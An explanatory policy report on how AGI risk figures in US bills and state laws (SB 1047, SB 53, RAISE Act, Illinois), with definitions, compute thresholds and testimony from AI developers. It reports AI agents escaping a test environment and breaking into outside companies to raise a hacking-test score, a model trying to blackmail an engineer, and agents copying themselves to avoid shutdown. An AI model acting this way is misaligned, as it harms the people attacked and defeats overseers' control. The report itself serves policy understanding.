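# How bills and government programmes deal with the risks of artificial general intelligence

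## What AGI is and how a bill can address it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks, such as planning, writing or analysing data. Several companies are trying to build it, and some of their leaders have warned for years that such a system could escape human control. Most AI bills nevertheless cover other subjects, such as faked images, hiring software and chatbots for children. That began to change in 2026, when members of the US Congress wrote bills about superintelligence and about AI systems that build better AI systems.

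It is not always easy to decide whether a text deals with AGI, because a statute can forbid exactly what people fear from AGI without using the term, and a bill can mention AGI in its preamble but impose no requirements.

### The terms

Researchers do not agree on a definition of AGI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes it as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on "all or almost all cognitive tasks". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires a system to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, it scores systems on ten equally weighted abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing. A score of 100% means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, from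 2025, scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics and none for storing long-term memories. Both models are old by now, but the scores show how wide a range of abilities a system needs to count as general. Even a system that scored 90% could have what the paper calls a form of amnesia, if the missing 10% was long-term memory.

Other definitions of AGI have little to do with cognitive ability. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered counting any AI that could generate $100 billion in profit as AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues reject this test because a narrow product like the iPhone can also make billions.

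Some researchers doubt that any short definition of AGI can work. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, because people differ widely and nobody has settled which tasks to count, how to combine the results, or what time and equipment to allow. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that human cognition is not general. This is a practical problem for legislators, because a company will want to know whether its next model falls under the statute, and a court may have to decide. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the same difficulty with defining "AI". A legal definition has to be broad enough to cover technology that does not exist yet and narrow enough to tell people whether the law applies to them.

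Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability across most domains. A system that outclassed the best people at virology, contract law, chip design and political persuasion would probably qualify, but a chess program that beats every grandmaster does not, because it can do nothing else. Some bills require only that superintelligence match human ability, so their definition is close to what most researchers call AGI.

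Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Bengio and colleagues add that there must be no clear path to regaining control, which separates it from an ordinary malfunction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes two routes to it. AI systems may actively undermine the controls. For example, an agent might copy itself to rented servers before its operator can switch it off, and keep working there. People may also cede control passively, as when a ministry lets software decide benefit claims until no staff member can do the job without it. The Singapore document reports that today's systems use limited abilities to undermine controls in certain scenarios. It treats this as evidence about components of the danger, and does not conclude that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

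Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, with less and less human input. The best-documented partial case is at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, spent 11 weeks examining how the company uses AI to build AI. Since October 2025 the models' benchmark scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* (2026). METR called that figure uncertain, and outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. People still ran the research, and The Indian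 Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), describes the models as working largely as research assistants.

How a bill defines recursive self-improvement affects when it starts to apply. CNA reserves the term for AI that builds stronger versions of itself without human intervention, a standard Anthropic had not met. A bill with that definition would start to apply only once people were no longer involved. If shrinking human input is enough, much of what METR described already counts. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that AI able to run the whole research cycle on its own could arrive before or after AGI, so a law that takes effect only once AGI exists could miss it.

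A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. GPT-4 was one in 2023 but no longer is. A definition that changes as models improve is an awkward legal test, so legislators usually use training compute instead, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

A compute threshold is a number of training operations above which a law applies to a model. The common figure in US texts is 10^26, a one with 26 zeros. Engineers estimate a model's total, roughly, as six times its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) times the tokens (word fragments) in its training text. Take a model with one trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

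6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25

That is just under the line. With 20 trillion tokens the same model comes to 1.2 × 10^26, and the law applies.

Legislators use the number of operations as a proxy for how capable and dangerous a model is. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls this measure simple and clean but imprecise. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) would use it only as a first filter, to identify models that developers must report to the regulator and that are then examined more closely.

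Even as a filter, a compute threshold can cover too many models or too few. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed it by the end of 2028. A law that applied only above 10^26 would have missed most of the Claude models that Anthropic, a leading developer, released in 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed on December 4 that most of them took fewer than 10^26 operations, some far fewer, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026).

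### From draft to law

A federal bill in the United States may start as a discussion draft, which a legislator publishes for comment before formally introducing the bill. A draft has no number or official standing. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes introduction as the first formal step. Only a member of the House or Senate can introduce a bill, which then receives a number with the prefix H.R. or S. and goes to the committee responsible for its subject.

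Most bills never get past committee. Committees receive far more bills than they can handle, and the chair chooses which ones to take up. The committee may hold a hearing, where companies, agencies and other witnesses give their views. The most important step is the markup, a meeting where members vote on amendments and then on whether to report the bill to the full chamber.

Passage means a vote of the whole chamber, and both chambers have to pass identical text. In the Senate it usually takes 60 of the 100 members to end debate, so a bill with a bare majority can still stall. Enactment is the last stage. The president has 10 days, excluding Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but rarely does. States follow a similar process that ends with the governor. California's governor, for example, vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill,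 in 2024.

Members of Congress have introduced hundreds of bills containing the term "artificial intelligence" since 2017, but fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. Nearly half of those were provisions inside spending or defence legislation, so an AI measure can become law without a bill of its own. A bill must become law within the two-year Congress in which it was introduced, and the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Sponsors of federal bills from late 2026 therefore have only weeks before they must reintroduce them.

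A president can act without a vote in Congress by issuing an executive order, which directs federal agencies under powers the president already holds. The next president can revoke it just as easily. President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, which ended the reporting requirement.

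A government plan is weaker still. It sets out what an administration intends to do, and agencies may act on it, but it does not legally bind companies. One example is the AI Action Plan that President Trump called for by executive order in 2025.

A policy agenda is the set of problems that a government or legislature says it will act on, in plans, speeches, orders and bills. AGI can be high on a country's agenda, with ministers talking about it every month, but appear in none of its statutes.

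### Three ways a text can treat AGI

Any of these documents, from a discussion draft to a national plan, can name AGI or superintelligence, describe the dangerous behaviour or harm without using either term, or do neither. The clauses in this table are invented examples.

| What the text does | Example | Does a search for "AGI" or "artificial general intelligence" find it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Names AGI or superintelligence | "No person shall deploy artificial general intelligence without a licence." | Yes |
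| Describes the behaviour or harm without the name | "A developer shall report any model that evades an order to shut down." | No |
| Does neither | "An employer shall tell applicants when software ranks them." | No |

The shutdown clause deals with one of the central fears about AGI, but a word search does not distinguish it from a rule about job applications, even with "superintelligence" added. Someone has to read the text to tell them apart. In American bills, a search for "AGI" also brings up tax law, where the letters stand for adjusted gross income.

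Describing specific dangers in a bill, instead of naming AGI, also has a legal advantage. An inspector can establish that a model evaded a shutdown order without first deciding whether it has the mind of a well-educated adult, and the clause applies even if the dangerous system arrives before AGI. But drafters can only describe dangers they have thought of. A clause that names AGI also covers dangers they did not foresee, if a court can tell what AGI is.

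Some cases fall near the borders, and these rules settle them:

- A text describes the behaviour if it covers AI systems that escape human control or improve themselves.
- It describes the harm if it covers what US bills call catastrophic risk: mass death or very large damage, with the numbers set in each text. This holds even if the text has in mind a person misusing the model. That is a generous rule, since a ban on helping people make bioweapons does little about a system that ignores its operators.
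- Bias, fraud and other everyday harms do not count. Nor does a compute threshold on its own, because it picks out models without identifying any danger.
- A text that both names and describes counts as naming.

### Three strengths of treatment

A text can name AGI or describe its dangers and still do very little about them. The weakest treatment is a mention, which requires nothing, as in "Congress finds that AI systems may come to resist correction." An order to study or test is stronger and requires a government body to find out more, as in "The Secretary shall test whether AI systems resist correction." The strongest is a binding duty or ban, which sets out what developers or others must or must not do, as in "No developer shall release an AI system that resists correction." These clauses, also invented, all concern AI systems that resist correction, and none of them names AGI.

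The strength of a clause is easiest to confuse when it concerns testing. A clause is a binding duty if a developer could break it. A bill that requires a government laboratory to test models that companies volunteer therefore contains an order to study or test, while one that requires companies to hand over their models for testing contains a binding duty. Requirements for developers to publish a safety plan or report an incident are also binding duties.

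A text's grade depends on the strongest clause that names AGI or describes its dangers. For example, a bill that warns of superintelligence in its findings but regulates only deepfakes counts as a mention, however strict its deepfake rules are.

The grade depends on what a text would do once in force, so the stage it has reached should be stated separately. A discussion draft that bans superintelligence outright binds nobody, but a company can be fined for breaching even a modest reporting duty in an enacted state law.

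## What AI developers and researchers have told lawmakers

Since 2023 the heads of leading AI companies have told legislators, often in person, that their technology could cause a catastrophe. At first they asked mainly for tests and licences. In 2026 they began to ask governments for ways to slow AI development, after test agents at OpenAI broke into outside companies.

### From 2023 to 2025

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that a new federal agency should license the most capable models. Two weeks later he signed a one-sentence statement, organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed it.

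In July Amodei spoke to the same subcommittee, mainly about misuse. He said that within two or three years AI might allow many more people to carry out large biological attacks. A week earlier his co-founder Jack Clark had addressed the first UN Security Council meeting on AI. According to ClickOrlando (2023), Clark said the world could not trust a handful of companies to guarantee the safety of systems nobody yet understood. He also asked for better ways to test them.

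Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 until November 2023, testified to the subcommittee on September 17, 2024. In *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (Toner, 2024), she described a gap between what people say inside AI companies and what they say in policy circles, which she thought was widest over AGI. She wrote that policymakers and the public often treated AGI as science fiction or a marketing ploy, while scientists and engineers at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and several other companies were seriously trying to build it. Many of those scientists and engineers, she added, thought it could be extremely dangerous.

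Toner complained that disputes over the definition of AGI kept disrupting the policy discussion. In her view, legislators did not need a perfect definition to see that companies were spending billions of dollars on machines that could do a growing share of human work. She made proposals that did not depend on one either, asking for transparency about safety tests and about models that companies use only internally, outside audits, and legal protection for employees who report dangers. She said she did not know how long there was to prepare or how hard it would be to control such systems.

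William Saunders, who had spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff, spoke at the same hearing. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he gave the senators OpenAI's definition of AGI: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". According to The Decoder's *AGI system could be built in as little as three years*, he accused OpenAI of neglecting security in its hurry to build AGI.

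In June 2025 the House committee on competition with China held a hearing on the AI race with China, but several members asked about AGI. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, said he was working on a bill called the AGI Safety Act. Jill Tokuda asked whether a country, perhaps the United States, might lose control of its AI and so create an independent actor that every government would have to deal with. Dusty Johnson, a Republican, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues. According to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, this level of awareness would have been unthinkable a few months earlier.

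Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, raised much of the alarm. He told members that the United States was in a race with China for economic and military advantage, but also in a race to superintelligence that everyone could lose. Clark, testifying for Anthropic, was more reassuring. When Neal Dunn, a Republican, asked about an experiment in which Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer, Clark replied that safety testing could reduce such risks, but Dunn said he was not sure he felt a lot better.

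That October the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates, according to the AI Safety Newsletter.

### The test incidents of July 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into other companies' systems. Their targets included Modal Labs and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents were trying to get a higher score on a test of hacking skill. Nobody had asked them to attack these companies. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports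 that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the models had also compromised part of the company's own research infrastructure and had been running with reduced safeguards.

Anthropic then reviewed its records of more than 141,000 test runs and found three incidents, according to Fortune (2026). In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, the company reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. These models had not needed to break out, because they already had internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes that access to an error in the set-up of a third party's test environment. It also describes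 a further case, which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had reported on August 4. The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

The intrusions were not a loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, because people stopped them and OpenAI locked away the main model responsible. The harm was small, and the models were running without some or all of their usual safeguards. But earlier warnings had rested mostly on forecasts and laboratory experiments, and lawmakers now had a case in which AI agents had attacked real companies on their own initiative.

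### The warnings that followed

On July 28, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of several rival companies published a joint statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories warned that once AI automates AI research, capabilities may grow faster than people can understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that progress, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan explains that a company that slows down alone risks losing ground to less cautious rivals, so the companies want rules that bind them all at once. By the next day, 1,224 people had signed, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

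Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on September 8. In a post on X, he wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before 2030. He added that executives softened their language for the press but expressed fear in private, Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* summarises his complaint as being that researchers see the hazards but feel pressure to carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. Coxon did not accuse the companies of faking their safety work.

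Four days later Amodei himself called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), giving two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The second was that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", and he thought a more capable group with the same faults could cause a catastrophe. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then seek a global arrangement that includes authoritarian states. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. President Trump called the idea that AI would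 take over and destroy the world a "hoax".

Amodei and Altman addressed the UN Security Council on September 23. Amodei said that badly managed AI could endanger "humanity as a whole" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk*). Bengio said that AI companies themselves admit to catastrophic risks, and he called on governments to license frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that the companies were right. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that worries about control did not justify pausing AI or constraining it with new global governance.

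By the end of November, Amodei had turned his proposals into an outline for a law. The outline, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), includes risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, measures to pace frontier AI development, and "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

### Which dangers they stress

Misuse was prominent in the early testimony. Clark and Amodei both raised it in 2023, and Saunders told senators in 2024 that a new OpenAI model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. Amodei later raised it again at the Security Council, where he asked countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons.

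A wider range of speakers, from company heads to academics, worry about loss of control than about any other risk. Toner explained that some of them expect literal extinction, while others expect people to gradually hand over decisions until they have no say in their own future. Altman told the Security Council, "We could lose control of the future to AI", which covers both outcomes.

Recursive self-improvement became a prominent concern later. Toner's written testimony does not discuss it, though a congressman, Nathaniel Moran, asked about it at the June 2025 hearing. A year later Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro argued that AI might soon be able to design its own successors, and that the world should have the option of a pause. Clark compared the situation to a car with a gas pedal and no brake, according to Quartz (2026). Self-improvement was then the main concern of *Pacing the Frontier*.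 Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed it, compared the process to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

Both company heads and their critics have raised the issue of concentration of power. Amodei and Altman asked the Security Council to make sure no single company or country ends up holding the power of AI. Altman said the most important decisions could not be left to "labs in San Francisco alone", according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Coxon objected that the companies were already making such a decision by developing this technology at all.

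Mass unemployment gets the least emphasis. Amodei lists "serious economic disruption" among the risks in his September essay, but neither of his two reasons for slowing down concerns jobs. In May 2025 he predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. A month later, when Representative Shontel Brown asked Clark about displaced workers, Clark talked about adopting AI more widely and did not mention Amodei's forecast.

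Some of the speakers have given odds or dates:

| Who and when | What they expect or fear | Odds or date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company scientists and engineers, as Toner described them in September 2024 | AGI | Many said within 10 or 20 years, some said 1 to 3 |
| Saunders, September 2024 | AGI | In as little as three years |
| Clark, June 2025 | AI comparable to "a country of geniuses in a data center" | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
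| Amodei, quoted by Toner in 2024 | Something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation | 10% to 25% |
| Hinton, quoted by Toner in 2024 | Humanity survives | Better than even |
| Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Over 10% within a decade |
| Amodei, September 2026 | A swarm of agents could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers | 6 to 12 months |

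These figures are hard to compare. Amodei's 10% to 25% has no time limit and includes disasters that most people would survive, while Hubinger's 10% covers only extinction within ten years. They are also personal judgements. Toner told the senators that no neutral, high-quality method exists for deciding between experts who disagree about where AI is heading. The figures show that people close to the technology consider a disaster quite possible, but they are a poor basis for calculating how much a safety rule is worth.

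### The dispute over the warnings' sincerity

A warning that a product could end the world also advertises the product's power. Anthropic was heading for a stock market listing in the autumn of 2026, and Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers took Amodei's September essay for a marketing ploy. Quartz described Amodei's earlier essay, from January, as partly a "positioning statement".

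Coxon's case is the hardest to explain with this theory. He resigned two months before his shares in Anthropic would have vested, and he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had nothing left to gain from "juicing up" the company's valuation. Hubinger still works there and may well have a financial interest, but he publicly agreed with Coxon and added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to align superintelligence, meaning to make it pursue the goals its developers intend. That would be an unlikely way to promote the company. Bengio and Hinton are academics who do not sell chatbots, and Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers.

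The signatures under *Pacing the Frontier* are weaker evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, so their employees were not defying them by signing. By one count that Mowshowitz quotes, which used staff numbers from LinkedIn, only 9.8% of people at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google signed. However, according to the list that akrolsmir (2026) copied in *Pacing the Frontier* on the first day, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names, so signing could do little for their reputations.

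In June 2025, Clark mostly reassured a congressional committee when he could have frightened it. This also fits badly with the marketing theory and is closer to Coxon's description of executives who sound calmer in public than in private.

Many of these developers and researchers probably mean what they say, but they could still be wrong. Newport recalls in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that a former OpenAI engineer was certain in 2023 that the company was only months from runaway self-improvement. METR found that AI has sped up Anthropic's progress, which makes the same fear more credible now than it was then, though people still run the research.

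Other critics think the companies want rules that suit them. A large developer can afford compliance costs that would put a start-up out of business, and a slowdown agreed among the leaders could preserve their lead. The Chinese newspaper Global Times, quoted by Alberto, accused Amodei of trying to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies". Amodei's own essay gives this some support, because he promises that coordinated pacing would not cost frontier developers their commercial advantage or the United States its lead. Trump, by contrast, wrote that strong regulation would drive the companies into "oblivion and bankruptcy".

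David Evan Harris, who used to work on responsible AI at Meta, testified alongside Toner in 2024. *Former OpenAI, Meta, Google officials urge Congress to adopt AI safety, transparency rules* reports him as saying that chief executives call for regulation in public while tech lobbyists try to block or weaken the legislation. OpenAI, for example, opposed California's SB 1047 that year. Anthropic has since accepted some burdens that no law required. It has let in outside evaluators, and in November it announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. But companies can reverse voluntary steps like these at any time.

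People outside the AI companies tend to ask for stricter rules than the companies do. Bengio wants licensing, and the signatories of the 2025 statement want to prohibit what several of the companies are trying to build. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for years, accused *Pacing the Frontier* of "softpedaling" the danger. Researchers and nonprofits have reputations and funding at stake too, but they gain nothing from rules that favour OpenAI over its competitors. Commercial interest therefore seems to influence the remedies the companies propose more than their descriptions of the danger, so a legislator can believe Anthropic's warnings and still be suspicious of its draft bill.

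A third group of critics holds that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is already doing. Four researchers, including Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, made this argument in March 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. They wanted attention on exploited workers, the taking of people's data, synthetic media and the power of a few companies. Senators heard from both camps at the 2024 hearing, where Mitchell and Toner testified (Hendrix, 2024, in *Transcript*).

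Most AI bills deal with present harms, which suggests that the warnings have not drawn lawmakers' attention away from them. Some remedies also address both present and future harms. Toner recommended audits, transparency and whistleblower protection partly because they would help with problems existing systems cause. The distinction between present and future harm has been less clear since July 2026. In September, while the Security Council was meeting, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website in June and accessed files that were not public.

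The critics' argument about time is stronger, because Congress has little of it. When Amodei published his September essay, the House had one week left in session before the midterm elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson said AI legislation could not be rushed.

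## California and New York: catastrophic harm without the term AGI

State legislatures acted sooner than Congress. California's legislature passed a bill on catastrophic harm from AI in August 2024. The governor vetoed it, but three states have since enacted such laws: California in 2025, New York in a version finalized in March 2026, and Illinois in July 2026. None of these texts defines AGI or superintelligence. Instead, they set thresholds for casualties and damage and list ways a model might cause them.

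### SB 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The Assembly passed it 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. It also covered companies that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on new data) using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million.

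The duties all served to prevent "critical harm", which could take four forms:

- a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage;
- conduct on the same scale that a model engages in with limited human oversight, and that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
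- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The bill did not define "mass casualties". The last item on its list was a catch-all, which matters for AGI because a court could have applied it to a danger nobody had thought of in 2024.

Before training such a model, a developer had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant halting the training and switching off every copy and derivative of the model under the developer's control. Operators of large computing clusters likewise had to be able to cut off customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model. Because the developer's duty covered only copies it controlled, the shutdown requirement would have helped much more before a model escaped than afterwards.

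The strictest clause would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, or from using it internally except to train or evaluate it or to comply with the law. Developers' safety tests would also have had to address the possibility that a model could help create another covered model in a dangerous way, which comes close to recursive self-improvement. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year.

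### The lobbying and the veto

Before the final vote, Fortune (2024) reported vocal opposition to the bill from Silicon Valley, including from OpenAI, Google and Meta. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set the rules for frontier AI and that the bill might drive engineers out of California. Its preference for federal rules was consistent with Altman's 2023 request for a federal licensing agency, but Congress was nowhere near creating one.

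Anthropic asked for amendments and got some of them, including one that reserved the largest fines for violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat. Amodei then wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he was not certain. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had all signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but of their companies only Anthropic came to favour the bill, and hesitantly. Musk, Hinton and Bengio supported it. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist at Stanford, opposed it.

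Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, which Kiowa County Press quotes, he objected that the bill would apply "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large systems, while small models could be "equally or even more dangerous". He also worried that it would curtail innovation. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), other critics feared that the bill's threshold would eventually capture routine development and miss smaller models trained more efficiently.

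The bill dealt with only part of this problem. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the threshold for the number of operations, but the $100 million minimum was fixed apart from inflation, so the bill would not have covered a dangerous model that cost less. The objection looks stronger now that Anthropic has disclosed how little computing power most of its 2026 models took. But it is a reason to choose a better threshold, and the law that Newsom signed a year later also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations.

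### What SB 53 kept and dropped

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of academics, with Li among its leaders, to advise him on frontier AI. The group, called the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, the report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection as near-term priorities. Wiener wrote a new bill along those lines, SB 53, which the newsletter calls the weaker sequel to SB 1047. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto.

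The law's central term is "catastrophic risk". In the text that AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, this means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident, in which the model does one of these things:

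- gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's item on evading control has no direct counterpart among SB 1047's critical harms, and it does not require the model to commit a crime. SB 53 therefore deals with the central fear about AGI more directly than SB 1047 did. The legislature's findings also mention "loss of control". The definition is otherwise narrower than SB 1047's, because it has no catch-all, doubles the damage threshold and adds the words "single incident".

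Most of the duties fall on large developers, meaning companies that have trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments. About every three months, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using models internally. Smaller companies with a frontier model must publish only basic facts about it, such as its intended uses.

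Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of being killed or badly hurt. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and loss of control or tampering with model weights (a model's adjustable numbers) that injures or kills someone. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

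The whistleblower rules forbid retaliation against employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, but they protect only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. Jacob Coxon, who trained models at Anthropic, might not have qualified. SB 1047 would have protected all employees, as well as contractors and advisers who worked on these risks.

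SB 53 contains no shutdown duty, no ban on unreasonably risky models and no compulsory audit. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, says that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill. Under SB 1047, the developer of a model that cost $100 million to train could have paid up to $10 million for a first violation that caused harm. SB 53 caps each fine at $1 million, less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to be fined.

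The remaining provisions mostly require developers to disclose information. Brookings says California chose transparency over control or limits on capabilities. A developer must keep the promises in its framework, but it decides how demanding those promises are.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025. The version it passed applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. Like SB 1047, that version barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

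Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would change it. She objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On March 27, 2026, she signed amendments that replaced most of the text with California's.

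The amended act, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has no ban on deployment, but it goes further than SB 53 in several ways. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and a repeat violation can cost $3 million. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers, will administer the law and can write further rules on reporting. The 50-person threshold is stricter than the 100 in New York's original act, but the new text has no whistleblower section.

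Illinois used the same definition of catastrophic risk and added outside audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on July 6, 2026, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The Senate's engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars auditors from having a financial interest in the developer, lets them see unredacted documents, and requires the developer to publish a summary of their findings. The auditors check whether a company has followed the law and its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

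Only California's law is in force today. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Illinois law takes effect the same day, but its framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A federal law could preempt all three.

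| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status on December 5, 2026 | Vetoed | In force | Starts January 1, 2027 | Starts in stages from January 1, 2027 |
| Scale of harm | Mass casualties or $500 million | More than 50 people or $1 billion, in one incident | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
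| Ban on models with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | From 2026 | None | None | From 2028 |
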